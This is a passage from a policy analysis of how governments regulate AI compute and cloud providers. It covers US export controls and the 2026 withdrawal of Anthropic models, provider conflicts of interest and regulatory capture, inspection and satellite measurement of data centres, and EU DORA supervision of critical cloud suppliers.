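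The guidance also let "bona fide operators" of data centres that already had the chips continue to use and service them until further notice, provided they otherwise followed export law. BIS didn't define "bona fide operator". Suppose a Malaysian company owns a building, a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary owns 2,000 H100s inside it, and a third company runs them. It is unclear which of the three is the operator, or whether any of them is "bona fide" if the subsidiary bought the chips without a licence during the confusion.

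A lack of input may explain this ambiguity, since any provider could have pointed it out. But the Diffusion Rule had already distinguished between the owner and the operator of chips, so BIS knew that they could be different companies. It may have chosen a vague term to leave itself discretion. The year of delay probably did more harm than the missing definition, and BIS could have avoided the delay without more consultation because companies had already asked the question.

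### The actions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to pull two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the market worldwide. It cited a cybersecurity risk, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft's Brad Smith* (2026). Later the government also urged OpenAI to postpone the general release of its GPT-5.6 models, though The Next Web reports no export order against OpenAI. At first only partners that officials had vetted could use the GPT-5.6 models. By 9 July Fable 5 was back online and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6 to the public.

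Smith, Microsoft's president, thought the government was right to act on an urgent warning about Fable but criticised its method. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they used export controls because they had no other tool. The action affected customers in the United States as well as abroad. Lawyers doubted that the action would survive a court challenge, because the controls were written before people used models over the internet.

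Customers had no published rules to help them predict any of this. The government hadn't disclosed who counted as a trusted partner or which models it would review next. Smith said businesses could not plan under such conditions. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called the Anthropic episode a lesson in depending on too few providers.

Officials had spoken to Anthropic before they acted, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain these problems. Smith complained about the lack of clear rules and suitable legal powers. Consulting cloud companies during the emergency would not have supplied either. A law passed beforehand could have specified who may order a withdrawal, on what evidence and for how long.

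### When governments should act first

The Fable case also illustrates the argument for acting quickly. If a model can help attackers break into computer systems, a government can't wait 60 days for comments. Publishing its reasons could show attackers which weaknesses to look for.

Export controls carry a further risk that buyers who know a limit is coming will stockpile chips. The Diffusion Rule partly dealt with this by counting exports towards the quotas from January, four months before companies had to comply, so a buyer who rushed to order in February would have gained little. But Oracle had been discussing a draft in public since December, and companies with the contacts to see that draft had an advantage because they could have ordered before the counting began.

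Denying companies time to lobby is a weaker reason for secrecy, since Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against the Diffusion Rule even without a comment period. The political calendar probably mattered more, because if BIS had published a draft for comment in January 2025, the next administration would have made the decision. BIS could have avoided that problem by seeking comments earlier, as it had been working on the policy for about a year.

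In October 2022, BIS quickly issued a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, without taking comments first. The rule lasted, but it had a technical gap that let Nvidia soon sell Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links between chips that kept it just below the limits. BIS changed the limits a year later. Nvidia could have warned BIS about the gap in advance, but it had a commercial reason not to.

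The core of the 2022 controls remained in force under presidents of both parties. Alan Estevez, who oversaw them under Biden, said they made it harder for China to make its own advanced chips (The National). He had an interest in defending them, and their effect on Chinese AI is still disputed. But they worked in the narrower sense that BIS could enforce and correct them.

### How much consultation would have changed

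The rules and proposals from Washington don't follow the pattern that the companies' argument predicts:

| Rule or proposal | Formal comments before it took effect? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | No | In force, with several revisions |
| Customer checks, January 2024 | Yes | Never became final |
| Reporting of large models and clusters, September 2024 | Yes | Never became final |
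| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | No, only before companies had to comply | BIS never enforced it, and rescinded most of it |
| Limits on rented compute, November 2026 | No | In force for less than a month |

The government had consulted on two of the proposals beforehand, and both failed as completely as the Diffusion Rule. Lawyers found errors in the draft on customer checks, but the Commerce Department never issued a corrected version. All three efforts began under President Biden and ended under President Trump, whose administration opposed much of Biden's AI policy. Five cases are too few to separate the effect of consultation from the effect of politics, but they are enough to reject the claim that rules fail mainly because officials didn't consult providers.

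The Diffusion Rule is also not evidence that factual errors cause harm, since nobody had to comply with it. Its errors would probably have delayed some harmless purchases and disrupted some contracts, but the government did not cite them as reasons for abandoning it. One reason it did cite was damage to relations with second-tier countries, which resulted from a deliberate choice to put them in that tier. Poland, for example, was on the favoured list in December and off it in January, so the drafters had considered its position and changed their minds.

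Earlier input would therefore have improved the rule's details but might not have saved it. BIS could have obtained much of that input without revealing its plans. It already accepts confidential business information in comments, and it could have asked providers privately how many chips they keep in each region, who owns and operates them, and what they have promised to deliver. A provider that expected a quota would have had a reason to overstate its needs, so BIS would also have had to check the answers against chip makers' shipment records.

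## Providers' interests and ways to check their advice

Providers have a stake in the rules they advise on, so regulators need to know what each company would gain or lose from a rule. They also need ways to test what the company tells them.

### What the largest providers own

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered five companies to answer questions about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Its staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). By then, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

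In return for investing in AI developers, the cloud companies received equity and a share of revenue, and in some cases exclusivity or a right to be consulted. The developers had to spend a large portion of the money on their investor's cloud. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it could reduce the amount a provider stood to lose. Suppose a provider invests $4 billion and the developer spends $3 billion of it on the provider's machines, which cost the provider $2 billion to run. If the developer then goes bankrupt, the provider has lost $3 billion instead of $4 billion, and it has also reported $3 billion in extra sales.

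A safety rule that slowed the developer's training would reduce both this provider's rental income and the value of its stake. Its advice on the rule is therefore less neutral than that of a provider with no stake that could rent its compute to another customer.

The partnerships also give providers information that they couldn't get from telemetry or bills. According to FTC staff, this includes details of models and development methods, the developer's finances, and its customers' usage. Some agreements may let the companies place engineers in each other's offices. An investor with this access can tell a regulator far more than an ordinary provider can, but it could also use the information to build competing products. The staff described such use as a possibility and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

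Cloud providers and AI developers have formed more financial ties since then. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would hold about 27% of OpenAI and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure compute. The three biggest cloud companies now all own part of Anthropic, so none of them can give a regulator disinterested advice on a rule that affects it.

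Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) studied a different conflict, between providers and their ordinary customers. In July 2025, in the final decision of its cloud services market investigation, it found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on rented infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. The CMA calculated that if weak competition kept prices 5% too high, British customers would overpay by about £500 million a year. It also found that Microsoft harmed competition through its terms for licensing its software for use on other companies' clouds.

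Amazon and Google, which sell competing cloud services, had both complained about those licences. Their complaint was self-interested, but the CMA could check it against contracts and prices, and largely agreed with it.

### How regulators come to serve an industry

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that companies often want regulation, because a licence or an expensive entry requirement keeps competitors out. A provider that asks for rules may therefore be as self-interested as one that opposes them.

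Capture doesn't require bribery. It can happen by several routes:

- **Control of information.** If only providers know what a duty would cost, officials may have to accept their estimate.
- **Agenda-setting.** A company that publishes the first detailed plan can influence which problems officials work on, before anyone drafts a rule.
- **Staff exchange.** People who understand data centres have often worked for a provider or hope to, and may share its assumptions.
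- **Funding.** Companies pay for research, conferences and think tanks, and give academics free computing. A researcher who needs that computing has a reason to avoid offending the donor.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about who was influencing American rules for general-purpose AI, and how. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academic research in ten and information management in nine. Seven interviewees described officials deferring to companies because of their high status. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules or none, or to rules that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

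The study is good evidence of how companies try to exert influence, but weak evidence of how often they succeed. Its counts record how many experts mentioned each route of influence, and an expert may mention lobbying because it is easy to see. The interviews also covered AI companies in general, so they can't show whether cloud providers have more influence than developers.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard for proving regulatory capture. A critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended and worked for the change. The first step is needed because people could otherwise describe any policy decision that went against them as capture.

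The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants took part. In *Coded for privileged access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported that the Commission gave model developers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, dedicated workshops with these experts, while other participants had much less contact with them. The third draft then moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess to a list of optional ones.

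This meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The companies had better access, and the text moved in a direction they favoured. But developers know the most about their models, so some extra contact with them was sensible, and the drafters may have had independent reasons to focus on catastrophic risks. The industry also disliked enough of the final code of July 2025 that Meta refused to sign it, though Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed.

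Spending on lobbying is easier to document than its effect. The same two groups added up companies' declarations in the EU's lobbying register and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions in 2025, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers every digital issue, so it is an upper limit on the companies' declared spending on AI lobbying.

### Who benefits from Microsoft's December plan

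Microsoft's plan of 8 December 2026 drew an accusation of self-interest the day it appeared. In *Microsoft spent years fueling the AI fire*, Endicott (2026) accused the company of double standards and wrote that its sudden push for rules looked like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Microsoft's position had also changed quickly. In February, Smith had said that AI companies didn't need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work (Hersey, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do*). By December, Microsoft was saying that the AI sector "will not save itself" (Giella, 2026, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*).

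The two statements are compatible if Smith thinks companies will behave well on child safety but not in a race to build the most powerful systems. He argued in December that the industry had created a system that nobody inside it controlled or felt fully accountable for, which would mean that even a well-meaning company can't slow down alone.

Microsoft answers the charge about small companies by saying that government testing would apply only to the most advanced models. The plan would also leave authority over requirements and important decisions with governments. But Smith's policy paper recommends that governments build on practices already emerging in the industry and draw on the industry's expertise from the start. Following this advice would save officials time, though it might also lead them to adopt procedures that Microsoft already has and its competitors would have to build.

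Limiting mandatory testing to frontier models also affects Microsoft's commercial interests. Its own MAI models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic on independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts*. If that is still true, the testing requirement would at first apply mainly to Microsoft's competitors, though Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and a small one in Anthropic.

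The exemption for open-weight models would benefit Azure. In July Microsoft signed an open letter supporting such models, and The Decoder pointed out that a wider choice of models on Azure gives customers less reason to use another platform. Cheaper models also improve Microsoft's margins, and a fragmented market keeps any one AI developer from threatening its cloud business. Microsoft argues publicly that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to the cloud market, which Microsoft dominates with Amazon and Google.

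Other parts of the plan would cost Microsoft money. Smith suggested that lawmakers consider limiting how much compute private companies use at the frontier, and Microsoft sells that compute. Constantin reported that he also told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 such compute might belong in a national laboratory "rather than at a company like Microsoft, or AWS or Anthropic". Advice deserves more weight when it goes against the adviser's interests. But until someone drafts a limit, Microsoft loses nothing by suggesting that Congress consider one. Its response to a bill that set a specific limit would be much better evidence of its motives.

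Anthropic's head of public policy welcomed the plan. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to go further by adding a compulsory waiting period and giving government evaluators almost the same access as employees. The two companies' support is weak evidence that the plan serves the public, because Microsoft supplies Anthropic and owns part of it. A regulator would learn more from a small cloud company's or a university's view of the plan.

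### Hyperscalers, neoclouds, chip makers and customers

The compute industry doesn't have a single interest. Each group's business gives it reasons to support some rules and resist others:

| Group | Reasons to support | Reasons to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Duties with high fixed costs, which they can afford more easily than small competitors | Switching rights, limits on compute, separation from their AI labs |
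| Neoclouds | Switching rights, a guaranteed supply of chips | Duties with high fixed costs, limits on foreign customers |
| Chip makers | Anything that increases the number of buyers | Export limits, controls built into chips |
| Ordinary customers | Switching rights, published prices, protection from sudden shutdowns | Monitoring of their work, costs that providers pass on |

These interests create unusual alliances. In 2025 Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip makers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft supported it publicly and Amazon privately, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Both companies would have had priority in buying the chips. In July 2026 Microsoft joined Nvidia, Meta and more than 20 other companies in urging the government not to restrict open-weight models broadly, as Miller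 (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*. Open models run on Nvidia's chips and Microsoft's cloud, whoever built them.

Regulators can use disagreements between chipmakers and cloud companies to check their advice. Nvidia has argued strongly against putting remote "kill switches" in chips, since foreign buyers might stop trusting them. A cloud company might prefer such a switch to a control it has to operate itself. If officials ask only a chipmaker or only a cloud company where to put a control, it will probably recommend the other's product. Asking both gives each a reason to point out flaws in the other's answer.

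This works less well when the companies depend on each other. CoreWeave disclosed in its 2025 share prospectus that Microsoft had provided 62% of its 2024 revenue. Nvidia supplied CoreWeave's chips and owned part of the company. CoreWeave might hesitate to contradict either company in public, so an official who wants a neocloud's independent opinion may have to ask in confidence.

Customers are the most numerous group and the hardest to organise. A hospital that pays slightly too much for cloud services has little reason to send a lawyer to a hearing, but a provider that collects the extra money from thousands of hospitals has a strong reason to send one. Surveys can gather customers' views. *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey in which American technology leaders said they chose Azure mainly to avoid fees and wanted regulators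 to intervene. Microsoft's competitors would benefit from that result, so an official using such a survey should find out who paid for it and how the respondents were chosen.

### Public comments and technical standards

Public comments give an agency arguments, legal objections and practical details from people it didn't know to ask. When the FTC invited comments on cloud computing in 2023, Vipra and West argued in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* (2023) that cloud companies had an incentive to reserve scarce chips for their own models or those of companies they had invested in. Vipra and West work at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies.

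The comment raised a worthwhile question and cited press reports that Microsoft was rationing AI hardware among its own teams, but it was written without access to the contracts. The FTC needed its legal powers to pursue the question, and it obtained information about contracts through compulsory orders. Its staff listed restricted access to compute among the areas to watch, without presenting it as an established practice.

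Companies can also flood a consultation with fake comments. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments about its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced about 8.5 million of those. Language models make it easy to write millions of comments that all look different. Agencies can reduce the problem by ignoring the number of comments, asking for evidence and requiring organisations to disclose their funding.

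Standards bodies turn vague legal duties, such as keeping adequate logs, into specifications that an auditor can test. The work is slow and technical, and companies can afford to send engineers to meetings for years. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that 55% of the 143 members of the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act came from companies or consultancies, and 9% from civil society.

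Standards need people who build the systems, so a committee with a majority of company engineers isn't necessarily a problem. But those engineers can write a standard that matches their employers' existing products, or delay one they dislike. The European standards missed their original 2025 deadline, although that doesn't prove anyone delayed them on purpose. Governments could fund independent engineers' attendance, publish each member's employer and funding, and keep the power to write the specification themselves if the committee takes too long.

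### Compulsory requests for data

A legal order can compel a company to hand over contracts, invoices and internal emails that it would not volunteer. The best documents are those that employees wrote for another purpose, such as a paper asking the board to approve a data centre. A company has good reason to give its own board an honest estimate of demand, even if it exaggerates demand to a regulator.

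The FTC's study also shows the delays. The agency issued its orders in January 2024, received information until September and published its report in January 2025. A study like this works for understanding contracts and ownership, but is too slow for tracking the number of chips, which grows every quarter.

The staff had to combine or anonymise figures to protect trade secrets, so outsiders can't check all of their conclusions. Political support can also disappear before anyone acts on the findings. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it published the report, said such partnerships could create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need to build AI, according to the FTC. She left that month when the president changed. By August, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), an analysis by a law firm, called the report's significance uncertain.

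A company can weaken an order by interpreting its terms narrowly. If a regulator asks how many accelerators a provider "operates", the provider might leave out those it rents from a neocloud. It can also deliver so many pages that the important one is hard to find. Precise definitions help, as does requiring a named executive to sign the answers and face a penalty if they are false.

Companies can also challenge the order in court. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to make cryptocurrency miners report their electricity use. Mining companies sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the agency should have consulted first. Within weeks, the agency abandoned the survey and agreed to destroy the data it had received. An agency that wants regular figures from AI data centres would be safer starting early and using the slower procedure,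 which includes consultation.

### Engineers and inspectors

These methods work only if officials can understand the answers. An engineer who has run a large cluster would know that a reported utilisation of 95% of peak speed is implausible, or that a company's statement about the machines it "operates" can exclude rented ones. Hiring 20 such engineers at $400,000 each would cost a regulator $8 million a year, roughly what a cluster of 100,000 H100s earns in 40 hours at $2 per chip-hour.

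Government pay scales rarely allow the salaries that companies pay engineers, so agencies often borrow staff from companies or hire people who will soon return to one. These engineers have current knowledge, but they may avoid decisions that would annoy their next employer. Banning them from working for regulated companies for a year after they leave government would reduce this conflict of interest but make the job less attractive. Higher pay and permanent careers would do more to reduce the conflict and attract engineers.

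A government can also learn by running its own machines. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Its engineers can measure how much power a training run draws, how often chips fail and how long a safe shutdown takes, and officials could use those measurements to check what providers tell them. Officials couldn't learn from it what discount Amazon gives Anthropic, or how a cluster 20 times larger behaves.

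Inspections yield facts about a particular site, such as which chips are installed and whether the meters work. Inspectors don't have to count every machine. A site with 100,000 chips in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks. If the provider has misreported what is in 5% of them, an inspector who opens 60 racks at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one:

*1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95*

If a provider has misreported only 1% of its racks, an inspector would have to open nearly 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a misreported one. This calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the racks and that nobody can change them before the inspection, so the result could be worthless if the provider gets a week's notice or leads the inspector on a guided tour.

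Providers have reason to control inspections closely, since an inspector could leak many customers' secrets. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia, an employee escorted them, and they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but not take anything away. Without copies, inspectors can't compare a document with the next year's version. A law could let inspectors take copies and make them personally liable for leaks.

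### Measurement from outside

Satellite images let researchers study a data centre without asking its owner. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a site needs cooling equipment in proportion to the power it uses. Epoch AI's researchers identify the cooling units in an image, estimate how much heat they can remove, and compare the result with building permits and company announcements. Images taken over time show how fast the site is growing.

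The number of chips at a site is much less certain than its power capacity. A site that can supply 100 megawatts could run about 71,000 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. With Nvidia's newer B200s, it would have fewer chips but more computing capacity. A site with either chip might look the same from above, as might one that has cooling installed but is still waiting for chips. An image also can't show who is renting the machines or whether they are training a model.

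Companies can make the estimate harder, for example by putting cooling equipment under a roof or applying for permits through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. They could also exaggerate their capacity by putting up buildings long before they have chips to fill them, whether to impress investors or to secure a place in the queue for electricity.

Electricity data is more informative, because the utility bills for the power it supplies and has no reason to understate the amount. But a site that generates its own power can draw less from the grid than it uses, and large batteries can smooth out the changes in power draw that reveal training. The utility also wants the data centre's business, so it may be reluctant to give a regulator more information than the law requires.

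Combining these sources is safer than relying on any one of them. Suppose a provider declares 40,000 H100s at a site where the utility's meter shows a steady 90 megawatts, enough to run about 64,000. The 34 megawatts that the declared chips don't need might supply ordinary servers, newer chips or 24,000 undeclared H100s. The regulator could ask Nvidia how many chips it shipped there, then send an inspector if the figures still didn't match. To hide the chips, the provider would need false records from two other companies whose own accounts depend on those records being right.

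### How financial regulators supervise clouds

Financial regulators already supervise cloud companies directly. They became concerned because so many banks had moved their systems to the same few providers that a failure at one could stop payments across a country. Each bank was responsible for its own supplier, but a medium-sized bank had little power to make Amazon open its records.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. European regulators combined the registers to identify the suppliers the financial system depended on, and in November 2025 they designated 19 as critical, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Because the information came from customers, a provider couldn't avoid designation by understating its importance.

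One of three EU financial authorities leads the supervision of each critical provider. The lead authority can demand documents and data, question staff, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to how the provider handles security or uses subcontractors. If the provider withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the authority can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a provider with $100 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is about $2.7 million a day, or about $500 million over six months.

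The authority has less power to make a provider follow its recommendations. A provider has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The authority can publish a refusal but can't fine the provider for it. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks suspend or stop using the service. That threat is only credible if banks can leave, so DORA also requires them to have tested exit plans for technology services, as Internet Policy Review notes.

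Britain's regime for "critical third parties" took effect at the same time. It applies only to suppliers that the Treasury designates, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them. A designated provider must map the systems behind its important services, test how it would cope with severe disruption, assess its own compliance every year and report major incidents. The regulators can also commission an outside expert to examine it. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers.

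An AI regulator could copy much of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) by requiring frontier developers to register their compute contracts, using the registers to decide which providers to supervise, and charging those providers for the cost of supervision. Supervisors who returned to the same companies every year would also learn what normal records look like, which they wouldn't learn from writing a single rule.

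But the precedent has limits. DORA protects continuity of service, which both the provider and the bank want. An AI regulator might have to investigate a customer that the provider would prefer to keep, or stop a service altogether. It would also need a different final sanction. Ordering Anthropic to leave Amazon would punish Amazon but also disrupt Anthropic's users, so the regulator would need the power to give the provider a direct order. Location is also a problem, because European supervisors can inspect a site outside the EU only if the provider consents and the host country doesn't object, and most frontier computing takes place in the United States.

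DORA's supervisors have overseen the providers they designated for little more than a year, so it is too early to judge whether the providers have become more reliable. Long-term contact creates a risk of capture, since a supervisor who sees the same company every month may start to share its view of what is practical. Rotating staff between providers and drawing each team from several authorities would reduce that risk.

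Lenders can also affect whether a data centre keeps running, and a supervisor that looks only at the provider's technology may overlook them. An article in Internet Policy Review describes a Meta data-centre project in Louisiana for which a separate company borrowed $27.3 billion, due in 2049. When the American data-centre operator Cyxtera entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023, some of its lenders, who could have refused, committed up to $200 million to keep it operating, and it reported no interruption. A supervisor of AI providers should therefore be able to demand loan agreements as well as network diagrams, and ask who would pay the electricity bill if a provider failed and its customers needed time to move elsewhere.
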